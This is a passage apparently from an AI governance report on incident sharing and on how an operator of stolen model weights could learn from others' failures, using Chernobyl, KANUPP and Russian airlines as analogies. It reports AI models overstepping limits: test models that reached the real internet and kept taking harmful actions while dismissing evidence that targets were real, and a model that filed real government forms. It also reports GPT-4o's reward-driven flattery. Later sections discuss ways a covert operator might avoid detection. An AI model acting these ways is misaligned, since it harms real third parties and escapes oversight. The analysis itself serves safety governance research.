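### What Anthropic did with the lessons

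The planned outside investigation was useful even before it began. While preparing records for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that its July search had missed a set of test runs with internet access, including the January intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review. The wider search found no further case as serious as the first four.

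Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to dismiss good evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. When researchers reran parts of the most worrying case with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable.

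A developer that acted on the July account would have checked its network settings. After reading the September account, it would also test how its models behave when those settings fail. This test matters more than the settings check to anyone who cannot be sure they have closed every route to the internet.

Anthropic built such tests itself, based partly on other companies' incidents, so an event at one developer changed what another tested. One test imitates parts of the attack on Hugging Face. Another gives a model a task that it can complete only by going outside the permitted systems. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no permitted solution.

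It is also a single well-documented case, and the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking diligent. Its dates are credible because they fit OpenAI's, and it published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident for others to examine. But a developer that searched and found nothing had little reason to announce it, and one that found something could keep quiet, as Google did for about seven weeks. Amazon and Microsoft also belong to the Forum, and the other four members' disclosures do not show whether either checked its own records. No one can yet tell whether the new tests have prevented an intrusion.

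## Histories of operators cut off from shared experience

Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026 because OpenAI had announced what its own models had done. By contrast, after a reactor accident at Leningrad in 1975, the Soviet ministry in charge kept the cause from other plants, including Chernobyl, which was about to open reactors of the same design.

Two other operators have run hazardous systems without the usual information about failures elsewhere. A Pakistani reactor lost its Canadian supplier's support in the 1970s, and Russian airlines have flown Western aircraft without the makers' help since 2022. All three operators had other serious problems, so it is hard to tell how much harm the missing information did.

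### Two warnings about the RBMK

The Soviet Union built large reactors called RBMKs. Water carried heat out of the core and also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. If more of the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power could rise and boil still more water. Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons.

Most of the rods had graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began to drop, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. If nearly all the rods started from the top, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore raise the power before lowering it. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

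The first warning came from Leningrad Unit 1, the first large RBMK. On 30 November 1975 an operator there disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. After a shutdown, xenon builds up in the core and absorbs neutrons, which makes the reactor hard to restart. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs what the crew did next, mostly from memoirs. The crew pulled out practically all the control rods, against the rules, and got only a small part of the core running. As they raised the power, that part overheated. A fuel channel burst, nearly 100 fuel assemblies leaked, and radioactive material escaped.

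The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that ran the nuclear weapons programme, while Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Power. The weapons ministry investigated the Leningrad accident and did not let the Ministry of Power take part or even see the files. Officially, the channel had burst because of a manufacturing defect.

In May 1976 the institute responsible for the physics of Chernobyl's reactor design called for an additional, faster shutdown system, according to a Soviet commission that reviewed the records in 1991. Chernobyl Unit 4 opened in December 1983 without that system. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, reprints the commission's findings with those of the agency's own safety advisers.

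The second warning came in late 1983, when engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. Engineers starting up Chernobyl Unit 4 found the same thing at about the same time. According to Chernobyl History, a website about the accident, the report that approved Unit 4 for operation recommended changing the rods, and Nikolai Fomin, later the plant's chief engineer, signed it.

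In 1984 the chief designer told all RBMK plants that it planned to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 of the 211. Nobody put this limit into the operating instructions, and the designer did not change the rods. The limit might not have helped much, since the Soviet commission calculated that it would still have allowed dangerous rod arrangements.

### What the Chernobyl operators knew

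The Leningrad accident changed how Chernobyl operated. The designers used more highly enriched fuel, added automatic controls and set a minimum for the "operating reactivity margin", which is roughly the amount of absorber still in the core, measured in control rods. If the margin fell below 15 rods, the crew had to shut the reactor down.

But nobody explained the most important reason for the minimum, which was that below it the shutdown system itself could become dangerous. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the minimum was meant to help them keep power evenly spread across the core, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The margin was also hard to check, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

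On 25 April 1986 the crew of Unit 4 at Chernobyl began reducing power for a test of whether a turbine could still drive the cooling pumps as it slowed down. That morning the reactivity margin, measured as an equivalent number of control rods in the core, fell to 13.2 rods, and the crew kept the reactor running. Shortly after midnight the power collapsed. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but the crew could reach only 200, even by pulling out more control rods. A calculation after the accident put the margin just before the test at eight rods. At 01:23:40 the crew pressed the shutdown button. Three seconds later the instruments registered a dangerous surge in power, which destroyed the reactor.

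The IAEA's advisers think the rods probably contributed decisively, though they accept that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. They also conclude that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, because the organisations running the plants did not exchange information.

Vitalii Borec's memoir, *Jak jsme připravovali výbuch Černobylu* (2005), partly contradicts this. Borec, a Chernobyl shift supervisor, was training at Leningrad in November 1975 when he saw the reactor speed up without any action by its operator. He recalls that the next day Leningrad's director would not let him read the shift log, but he says he told Chernobyl's managers and his fellow reactor engineers what he had seen.

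In 1984 Borec also attended a meeting in Moscow on all the known faults of the RBMK. The designer's representatives refused to sign any record that mentioned even one of them. The chairman signed it alone, and Borec says a copy marked for official use reached Chernobyl's managers. On the morning before the accident, he noticed the low margin, remembered Leningrad and asked a colleague to have the test stopped. More than ten years later, the colleague told him the test's leader had refused.

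Borec wrote this long after the events, and Yusov and colleagues note that he did not see the Leningrad accident. But his account of the last morning fits the plant's records, which show the margin below the limit at that time. It is also compatible with INSAG-7 if the warnings reached some managers and engineers but not the crews. In that case, secrecy did harm mainly by keeping the crews from learning the reason for the limit. A crew that thinks the limit exists to keep power evenly spread has much less reason to obey it than one that knows the reactor could explode.

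INSAG-7 lists poor exchange of safety information as one of nine broader problems behind the accident. The others include a design that broke the Soviet Union's own safety standards, inadequate analysis and a weak regulator. Managers also put output first; the Leningrad crew had broken the rules partly to avoid losing its bonus. INSAG-7 also criticises Chernobyl's crew for changing the test plan on the spot. The Soviet commission put more of the blame on the designers. Its chairman, Nikolai Steynberg, had worked at Chernobyl, which gave him some reason to defend the staff. But the designers' own letters and proposals support the commission's view that they knew about the faults.

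The designers already knew about the problem with the rods. The operators had no power to redesign them, but sharing could have given them a reason to refuse to run at low power with so few rods in the core. It is less certain that they would have refused. The IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had also failed to act on the lessons of Three Mile Island, which were public.

The secrecy continued after the explosion. Steynberg, who was then at Balakovo, another Soviet nuclear plant, describes the following days in *Чернобыль* (Kopchinsky and Steynberg, 2011). The authorities banned calls to Chernobyl, and Moscow sent coded orders to check fire safety and look for hydrogen without saying what had happened. On 1 May a colleague told him that a woman who had travelled from Chernobyl had radioactive silver in her body. Steynberg knew that the sensors inside the core contained silver,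 so he realised that the reactor no longer existed.

### KANUPP after Canada withdrew

KANUPP was a small reactor near Karachi that Pakistan began running commercially in 1972. Canada had supplied it and used the same basic design, called CANDU, at home. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from another Canadian-supplied reactor. Canada then demanded stricter safeguards from its customers, and in 1976 it cut off fuel, spare parts and technical help to Pakistan, which had not accepted them.

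Pakistani engineers kept KANUPP running by learning to make fuel and some of the parts themselves. Over its lifetime, the plant generated well under half the electricity it could have. A shortage of parts or fuel could explain that as easily as a lack of safety information, and nobody appears to have published an incident record detailed enough to separate the causes.

In August 1983, a pressure tube burst in a CANDU reactor at the Pickering plant in Ontario. These tubes hold the reactor's fuel and the hot water that flows around it. KANUPP's tubes used the same early type of alloy, which the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, describes as extremely prone to becoming brittle. Pakistan could learn of the burst from public reports, but it lacked the inspection tools and test results that Canadian operators had, which made it harder to judge how long its own tubes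 would last.

Some of this help later resumed, mainly for safety reasons. The IAEA sent review teams, Pakistan joined WANO, and the CANDU Owners Group, through which operators of these reactors share research and experience, organised a major rehabilitation of KANUPP. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility objects that this went far beyond exchanging information. It argues that without Canadian help Pakistan would almost certainly have had to close the plant, so refusing to help would have been a very effective sanction.

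That prediction is hard to reconcile with the years in which Pakistan ran the reactor alone, though the tubes were also aging. KANUPP closed in 2021 without a major accident. One small reactor's record is weak evidence that isolation was safe, for the same reason that five years without an accident are weak evidence about an accident rate.

### Russian airlines after 2022

In April 2022 Russia's passenger fleet had 1,287 aircraft. Foreign companies had built 817 of them, and these carried 95% of the traffic, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023). Airlines leased about 700 aircraft from foreign owners and refused to return them when Western governments imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian government let the airlines move most of these aircraft to its own register, and the airlines became responsible for maintaining them.

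Boeing stopped providing Russian airlines with parts, maintenance and technical support in early 2022 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Russian airlines continue operations with western-made fleet*). Airbus's chief executive said his company could no longer monitor and support the airlines' aircraft as it normally would (Air Freight News, *Russian air travel is back, but aircraft lack service, parts*). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, suspended all its approvals of Russian maintenance organisations. European firms may still tow a sanctioned aircraft out of the way or fix a leak that could pollute the ground, but they may not help keep it fit to fly.

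| What the airlines lost | What they have used instead |
|---|---|
| New parts from the makers | Parts smuggled or imported through other countries, or taken from grounded aircraft |
| Maintenance by approved foreign workshops | Their own workshops and other Russian ones |
| The makers' engineering advice | Their own engineers' judgement |
| Software upgrades | No clear substitute |
| Up-to-date manuals and service bulletins | Probably old copies and unofficial ones |

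The bulletins matter most for learning from others' failures. When several airlines find cracks in the same part, the manufacturer sends a service bulletin to every airline with that model, explaining how to inspect and repair it. If the fault is dangerous enough, a regulator makes the work compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. American and European regulators publish these directives, so Russian engineers can still read them. But a directive often refers to the manufacturer's bulletin for the repair procedure, and many bulletins never lead to a directive.

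Russian airlines also have to make some decisions without the manufacturer. *Russia's Ural Airlines to Extend Airbus A320 Lifespan Amid Parts Shortages* (The Moscow Times, February 2026) reported on Ural's plan to keep its A320s flying for longer. The work would be done at a centre that Airbus has not certified and would take the aircraft past 96,000 flight hours, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Airlines Face Mounting Risk After Five Engine Breakdowns*. Airbus knows how A320s age at airlines around the world, but Ural mainly has its own aircraft to go by. Other Russian airlines fly the same model and could pool their experience with it.

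From January to late November 2025, Russian airlines had more than 800 reported malfunctions that led to a cancelled flight or an emergency landing, compared with just over 200 in the same period of 2024. *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2025) takes these figures from Novaya Gazeta Europe, which used data from a monitoring channel called Aviaincident. There were four emergency landings in one week in late January 2026.

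The rise from 200 to 800 malfunctions is far too large to be chance, and more flying probably does not explain it. Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026) reports that passenger traffic fell in 2025 as the fleet shrank. But the monitoring channel may have become better at finding malfunctions, and crews worried about their aircraft may cancel or divert more readily. Aircraft also wear out gradually, so a fourfold increase in one year, the fourth under sanctions, is surprisingly abrupt and could partly reflect a change in how people reported or counted malfunctions.

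Some of the other figures are weaker. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance* reports 11 engine failures between 1 December 2024 and 20 January 2025, more than double the number in the previous two months. If there were five in those two months, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20, and journalists are more likely to write about bad periods. Much of the coverage also comes from Ukrainian or exiled Russian outlets, which have an interest in showing that sanctions hurt. Russian officials have reason to play down the damage, but the head of the country's aviation agency has acknowledged that airlines had to retire 58 aircraft in 2024, according to The Odessa Journal.

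Poor oversight could also explain some of the malfunctions. Novaya Gazeta Europe notes that Russia's safety record was already much worse than those of developed countries before the war. BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Civil Aviation in 2025* reports that, after a fatal crash in July 2025, Angara Airlines was found to have falsified maintenance logs, ignored mandatory airworthiness directives and employed unqualified technicians. The aircraft was a Soviet-built Antonov An-24, so the loss of support from Boeing and Airbus cannot explain that crash.

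A fairer test would compare Western aircraft in Russia with aircraft of the same model and age elsewhere, per flight. Even that would not separate the effect of missing bulletins from the effect of missing parts, since an airline that knows which valve is about to fail still needs a new one.

### How close each case comes to a covert operator

| | Soviet RBMK plants | KANUPP | Russian airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
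| Who cut off the information | The Soviet ministry that ran Leningrad | Canada | Western governments and manufacturers |
| Did others know about the operator? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What else it lacked | A safe design, good analysis, a strong regulator | Fuel, parts, engineering help | Parts, software, approved maintenance |
| Value as evidence about a covert operator | Moderate | Low | Low |

The Soviet case is the most useful because secrecy is central to it. Leningrad and Chernobyl also had the same basic design, so a fault at one was very likely to exist at the other, much as a fault in a model's weights exists in every copy. But the weapons ministry knew exactly whom to warn and chose not to, whereas a developer cannot warn a thief it has not found. Chernobyl's operators also received some of the corrections, without the reasons for them. A thief would receive no corrections unless the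 developer published them or the thief stole the newer version as well.

The other two cases probably exaggerate some of the difficulties facing a thief of model weights. Pressure tubes become brittle and engines wear out, but weights do not degrade, and a thief can buy ordinary replacements for worn-out computers. The closest parallels are the software upgrades and service bulletins that Russian airlines lost, and no available figures isolate the effect of losing them.

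Both cases also understate the difficulty for a covert operator, which cannot ask for help openly as Pakistan and Russia could. In September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, to ease the restrictions on maintaining more than 700 Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Canadian engineers returned to KANUPP because the reactor's location was public knowledge and people had reason to worry about it.

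## What membership demands, and whether a covert operator could meet it

Nearly all sharing networks check an applicant's identity before admitting it, many expect it to report its own failures, and a few inspect it. A covert operator could probably submit an occasional report but would struggle to pass the identity check.

### What the networks ask for

The chemical industry's Process Safety Incident Database, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) set up in 1997, has fairly typical terms. The 2008 version of AIChE's *Participant's Agreement for Participating in CCPS Process Safety Incident Database* requires a manufacturer to sign with its name and address, pay an annual fee and submit a minimum number of accident or near-miss reports detailed enough to meet a quality standard. AIChE can expel a company that doesn't contribute, and can close the database if members send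 too few reports.

An administrator at each company approves its reports before they enter the database, and AIChE's *Participation in PSID* asks each company for at least one report a year. A flow chart in AIChE's *PSID Overview* shows that AIChE's own administrator can send a report back with questions. The database does not record which company an incident came from unless the company arranges otherwise. AIChE's *Project Scope* bars members from passing the contents to outsiders. In return, members can search records that AIChE estimates cover at least ten times as much exposure as the largest single company's collection.

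Banks share reports of cyberattacks and fraud through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* limit full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations, which FS-ISAC vets first. Each member has a named contact. Reporting is voluntary, and FS-ISAC's alerts omit the name of the firm that supplied the information. Small American banks can choose to receive only critical alerts and share nothing, but they still have to apply under their own names.

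The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of computer security companies, is stricter about contributions. Every member has to connect to its platform and share a minimum amount of data, according to the ISAO Standards Organization. In Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone*, an incoming member of the alliance's board says that a company cannot pay to avoid sharing.

The AI Incident Sharing initiative, run by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is the most open of these networks. Anyone can submit an incident. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised data on other incidents.

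| Network | Who can join | What a member gives |
|---|---|---|
| INPO (nuclear power) | American nuclear utilities | Event reports, a contact for questions, money, staff, and access for inspectors |
| Process Safety Incident Database (chemicals) | Manufacturers that belong to AIChE's safety centre | A signed agreement, a fee and normally at least one incident a year |
| FS-ISAC (finance) | Vetted, regulated financial firms and their associations | A named contact and a fee; reports are voluntary |
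| Cyber Threat Alliance (computer security) | Companies with threat data to share | A connection to the platform and a minimum amount of data |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that MITRE accepts, usually after they submit an incident | An incident report |

Nuclear utilities also had to satisfy their insurer, which expected them to stay in INPO. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, all well-known companies, so a covert operator could not join unnoticed.

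These networks differ more in what they require members to contribute than in what they require members to reveal about their identity. FS-ISAC allows members that never report anything, but not members it cannot identify. That is a problem for a covert operator, which could submit a report more easily than it could identify itself.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identify seven choices involved in setting up an incident reporting system. They reviewed systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column of the table applies their framework to a covert operator.

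| Choice | Options | Consequence for a covert operator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | It has to avoid any system that might punish it |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments may report | It could pose as a user more easily than as a company |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | The theft of its model is itself a security incident |
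| How close the event came to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | It may be the only one who knows about its near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Nobody can enforce a duty on an operator they don't know about |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone (open), a few trusted people (confidential) or nobody (anonymous) | Only an anonymous report is reasonably safe |
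| What happens next | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action | It can read public disclosures, but an audit would expose it |

Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering their mistakes if they expect a fine. Legal protection encourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court.

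Protection does not guarantee that operators will join. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railroads, modelled on ASRS. Only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. If a covert operator would have stayed out of such a network anyway, as most railroads did, hiding does not deprive it of any benefits of membership.

Wei and Heim found that when the law requires companies to report, the authority usually knows which company is reporting. There is little guidance on reporting anonymously. Of 30 articles they reviewed on AI incident reporting, 21 did not discuss whether reporters should be anonymous.

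### Why members have to give as well as take

A company would prefer to read everyone else's reports and send none. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses an economic model to show how this temptation can ruin a sharing network.

In one version of the model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security. A firm's chance of a breach is

1/((x + 1)(y + 1)),

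where x is its own spending and y is the part of the other firm's spending that it benefits from through sharing. If the other firm shares nothing, y is zero. If it shares everything, y equals all of its spending. Each firm tries to minimise its total cost, which is its spending plus its expected loss from a breach.

Suppose a breach would cost either firm 100.

- **Neither shares.** Each firm does best by spending 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. Its expected loss is 10, so its total cost is 19.
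- **Both share everything.** Each spends only 3.64, and the chance of a breach falls to 4.6%. The total cost is 8.28 each.
- **Firm A takes but does not give.** Firm B learns nothing from A, so it spends 9 and has a total cost of 19. A benefits from all of B's work and needs to spend only 2.16 itself. Its chance of a breach is 3.2% and its total cost is 5.32.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
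| **A shares** | A pays 8.28, B pays 8.28 | A pays 19, B pays 5.32 |
| **A withholds** | A pays 5.32, B pays 19 | A pays 19, B pays 19 |

If B shares, A saves almost 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A pays 19 whatever it does. A therefore has no reason to share, and neither does B, so they can easily end up paying 19 each when they could have paid 8.28.

Sending a report is free in this model. A firm that shares loses out only because its partner learns from the report, spends less on security, and so has less to teach in return. Real reports also take staff time and may help someone sue the sender. If sharing cost 1, a firm whose partner withheld reports would pay a total of 20 if it shared and 19 if it didn't, so it would be more tempted to withhold.

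A network can solve the free-riding problem by cutting off members that don't contribute. A firm then has to choose between 8.28 and 19, and it will share. This is a good reason for the Cyber Threat Alliance and the chemical database to require minimum contributions. The network also has to check the quality of reports, because a member could otherwise meet its quota with trivial ones.

Gordon and colleagues suggest a more ambitious remedy. The network would charge each member for the other members' losses, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then care about its partners' breaches as much as its own. The network must be able to measure each member's losses and bill each member, so the scheme would not work for a covert operator.

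Some evidence suggests that firms report too little when nothing requires them to report. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an industry sharing centre. Wei and Heim describe later research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

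But other incentives can work. ASRS can let anyone read its database without contributing because the government pays for it and pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting. The model has only two identical firms, so its numbers illustrate the temptation but don't measure how strong it is in any real industry.

A covert operator that is shut out completely pays 19, the same as a firm with no partner. If it could read everything the members learned, it would pay 5.32, less than any member. How much it loses by hiding therefore depends on how much the members know and how much of that they keep to themselves.

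In AI, members may not yet have many lessons to keep to themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry. That may change. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and began designing a process for doing so. If the government passes the lessons on only to known developers, a covert operator will fall further behind.

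### The argument for exclusion

Even a network that never asked for names might be closed to a covert operator if its reports gave it away. The argument runs as follows:

1. A useful report needs particulars, such as the model, the set-up and the date.
2. Those particulars point to the model and to whoever is running it.
3. A covert operator cannot risk being identified.
4. A covert operator therefore cannot send useful reports.

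To be useful, most reports need specific details. MITRE (2024) considers it vital to know which AI components, systems and users an incident affected, who the attacker was and how it was detected. MITRE (2025) later planned vulnerability reports that others could verify and reproduce.

A recent case shows why. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had found and submitted a real form on a State Department website when the practice copy it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, Hoefer reports. Anthropic told the government, and none were processed. If Anthropic had said only that a model had sent forms to a government website, every agency with an online form would have had to wonder whether it was affected.

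But another AI developer could learn something from a much vaguer report. "An agent may look for the real website if the practice one fails" is enough to suggest a test and identifies nobody, so a covert operator could safely publish lessons like it. Readers would not know whether the event had happened, how often it happened or whether a different model was likely to do the same. Denton's comments about the NRC suggest that an unsigned warning would also get low priority. Many general lessons are also already familiar, such as not giving an agent more access than it needs.

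The details in a report can identify its sender if few others could have sent the same report. Suppose 10,000 organisations lawfully use a model, and someone reports the September accident from the invented hospital case. If one in 50 of those organisations is a hospital, 200 remain. If one in 20 of the hospitals lets an agent delete records, ten remain. If one in ten of those had a broken backup that Sunday, only one remains. An engineer would want all three details. If the remaining hospital says nothing happened there, the developer has good reason to suspect an unauthorised copy. The developer can also search its logs, if it kept them, for the requests described in the report. If the developer has never released the model, naming it would be enough to reveal the theft.

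Even then, the developer would learn that somebody has a copy, but not necessarily who. Some covert operators could accept that. An intelligence agency that expects no prosecution has less to fear from suspicion than a criminal gang. The claim that no covert operator can take the risk is therefore too strong.

The better reason for a covert operator to keep quiet is that it would gain little by reporting. A report mainly helps other operators, and an unknown sender does not earn membership by sending one. The risk of exposure also grows with each report. If each report had a 2% chance of exposing the sender, the chance of exposure would be 18% after ten reports and 64% after 50. Members of a network are supposed to keep reporting, so membership would keep adding to a covert operator's risk.

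The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. A covert operator can occasionally send a useful report, but it would find it much harder to send detailed reports for years and answer questions about them, as the stricter networks expect of their members.

### Posing as a lawful operator

If the developer also sells access to the stolen model, the covert operator could report a failure as if an ordinary customer had seen it. The operator could then name the model and quote the request that caused the failure. The developer could try the request, correct the fault and perhaps reply.

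This works best for faults in the weights, which the thief's copy shares with the version on sale, and much less well for failures that depend on how the thief has set up its copy. The developer's filters might also stop the failure from appearing in the version on sale, so its engineers could not reproduce it. When they asked about the customer's set-up, the thief would have to refuse to answer or lie, and a lie could send them looking for the wrong cause. A customer also talks only to the supplier, so it does not hear what developers tell one another.

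A thief that owns a lawful AI business could join a network in that company's name, receive the same warnings as other members, and apply them to the stolen model. This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument that covert operators cannot join, though it applies only to organisations with a real business that can survive vetting. The company's staff could ask other members about a problem with the stolen model only if the lawful system had the same problem, or if they were willing to pretend it did.

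A thief might also be able to report incidents by claiming to run an open model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting that covers open models and AI agents as well as the largest developers. Such a system might have to accept reports from people nobody has vetted, because anyone can download and run an open model. But the thief's false claim would lead engineers to search for the fault in the wrong weights.

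### Anonymous reports, go-betweens and cryptographic proof

An anonymous report would protect a covert operator best, but Wei and Heim note that such reports may be less reliable and can make it difficult or impossible to follow up, as ASRS does by calling pilots.

A network could follow up on anonymous reports by giving each one a number and letting the sender return to answer questions. It still could not inspect the sender's logs or interview its staff. It also could not tell whether three similar reports came from three operators or one, which would make it hard to estimate how common a fault is. A rival could also invent an incident to waste a developer's time.

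A trusted go-between would solve more of the problem. FS-ISAC does this for banks. It checks who sent a report and hides the name from the other members, so they can trust that the report came from a real bank, and FS-ISAC can go back to that bank with questions. But a covert operator would be asking the go-between to conceal a crime. FS-ISAC's rules allow disclosure of members' confidential information under a court order, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the authorities. A less scrupulous go-between might keep the secret, but other operators would have little reason to believe its assurances about a sender they could not check.

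Cryptography can remove the need to trust a go-between with every report. A network would check each applicant's identity once and give it a secret digital credential. When a member sent a report, it would attach a mathematical proof that it held one of the network's credentials, without revealing which one. Readers would know that the report came from a member, and the network could let the same unnamed member answer questions later. This could help an AI developer that wanted to report an embarrassing failure without its competitors learning whose it was. It would not help a covert operator, because the network checks an applicant's identity before issuing the credential.

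The operator might instead try to prove that the model produced a particular output. In principle, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its weights, and someone with a copy of them could prove that weights matching the fingerprint had produced that output. This would answer the main doubt about an anonymous report, which is whether the model behaved as described. It would not prove that a backup had failed or that a patient had died. And if only the developer and its hosting partners are supposed to have the weights, a valid proof from anyone else would also show that the weights had been stolen.

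## One-way learning: reading about failures without reporting back

An operator that cannot join a network can still read what others publish about their failures. This is one-way learning, because the operator cannot report, ask questions or receive a warning in return. To make use of somebody else's failure, it has to:

1. hear of the failure;
2. judge whether its own system could fail in the same way;
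3. find out anything important that the published account leaves out;
4. change the system;
5. check that the change works;
6. hear of later corrections to the account or the remedy.

Hiding makes some of these steps much harder and hardly affects others.

### A flattering model, step by step

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If a thief had copied the updated weights that weekend, and a staff of 20 now asked the model to review their plans, it could do them real harm by praising bad ones.

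The thief would hear of the fault within days, and hiding would be no disadvantage at this step. Users complained publicly, OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and it had published an explanation by 30 April.

The thief could also judge fairly easily whether the fault applies. It might not know which version of GPT-4o it had, but it could describe a foolish plan to the model and see whether the model praised the plan. A fault that appears only in unusual settings would be much harder to test for.

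However, complaints alone can point to the wrong cause. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three product changes and found that the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, was unaffected. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) recounts that a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms were confusing because each change affected different users at different times.

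Someone running a stolen Claude model on other software would have had none of these faults, but until Anthropic published its account on 23 April, they could have spent weeks looking for a fault in sound weights. A lawful API customer could at least have asked Anthropic whether the model had changed.

The thief with GPT-4o would also have questions. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a much fuller account, which Willison welcomed. During training, a reward signal scores a model's answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kinds that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports.

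The thief would get this fuller account without asking, because other people complain when a published explanation is thin, and everyone can read the improved version. But some questions matter only to the thief, such as whether the flattery is worse without the instructions that ChatGPT normally gives the model. OpenAI might know the answer, but the thief cannot ask. Many small customers would not get an answer either, so the thief's disadvantage is greatest when compared with another large developer.

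Changing the system is harder still. OpenAI restored an earlier version without its customers having to do anything, but the thief has only the version it copied. It could try to retrain the model, or it could instruct the model to be more critical, which might help in ordinary use but would leave the tendency in the weights.

The thief would then have to check whether its remedy had worked, and OpenAI's own checks had missed the original fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI told its testers to look at tone and style but didn't mention flattery. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but ordinary users liked the update in trials, so OpenAI released it. Afterwards OpenAI decided that bad behaviour could block a release and added an early testing phase, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*.

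The thief can apply the obvious lesson and test for flattery directly instead of relying on whether users are pleased, but it lacks ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. If one person in 500 would notice such a fault and complain, a staff of 20 has only a 4% chance of including anyone who would.

The thief can easily read published corrections, but it would miss those a supplier sends privately, such as Fireworks' second warning to Notion. It also cannot press for another correction. After Anthropic said it had fixed Claude Code, Fortune (2026) quoted a user who doubted that all the problems were gone. Anthropic could investigate a complaint like that, but a covert operator that found a published remedy didn't work would have to keep that to itself.

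### Knowing enough to use what you read

OpenAI's account is most useful to people who train models. Another developer could learn from it that one reward signal had weakened another, and check its own training for the same problem. A thief that has never trained a large model has no such signals to examine and may not understand what to change.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company needs related knowledge of its own to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it. They called this ability absorptive capacity. Their evidence includes an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they better understood the programming concepts.

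Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a company can simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring experts. New staff also need to know the company's own systems, routines and problems, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. Cohen and Levinthal cite research in which new technical staff took considerable time to become integrated. Hiring experts would help someone who stole a model even less, because the people who know the model's history best work for the developer.

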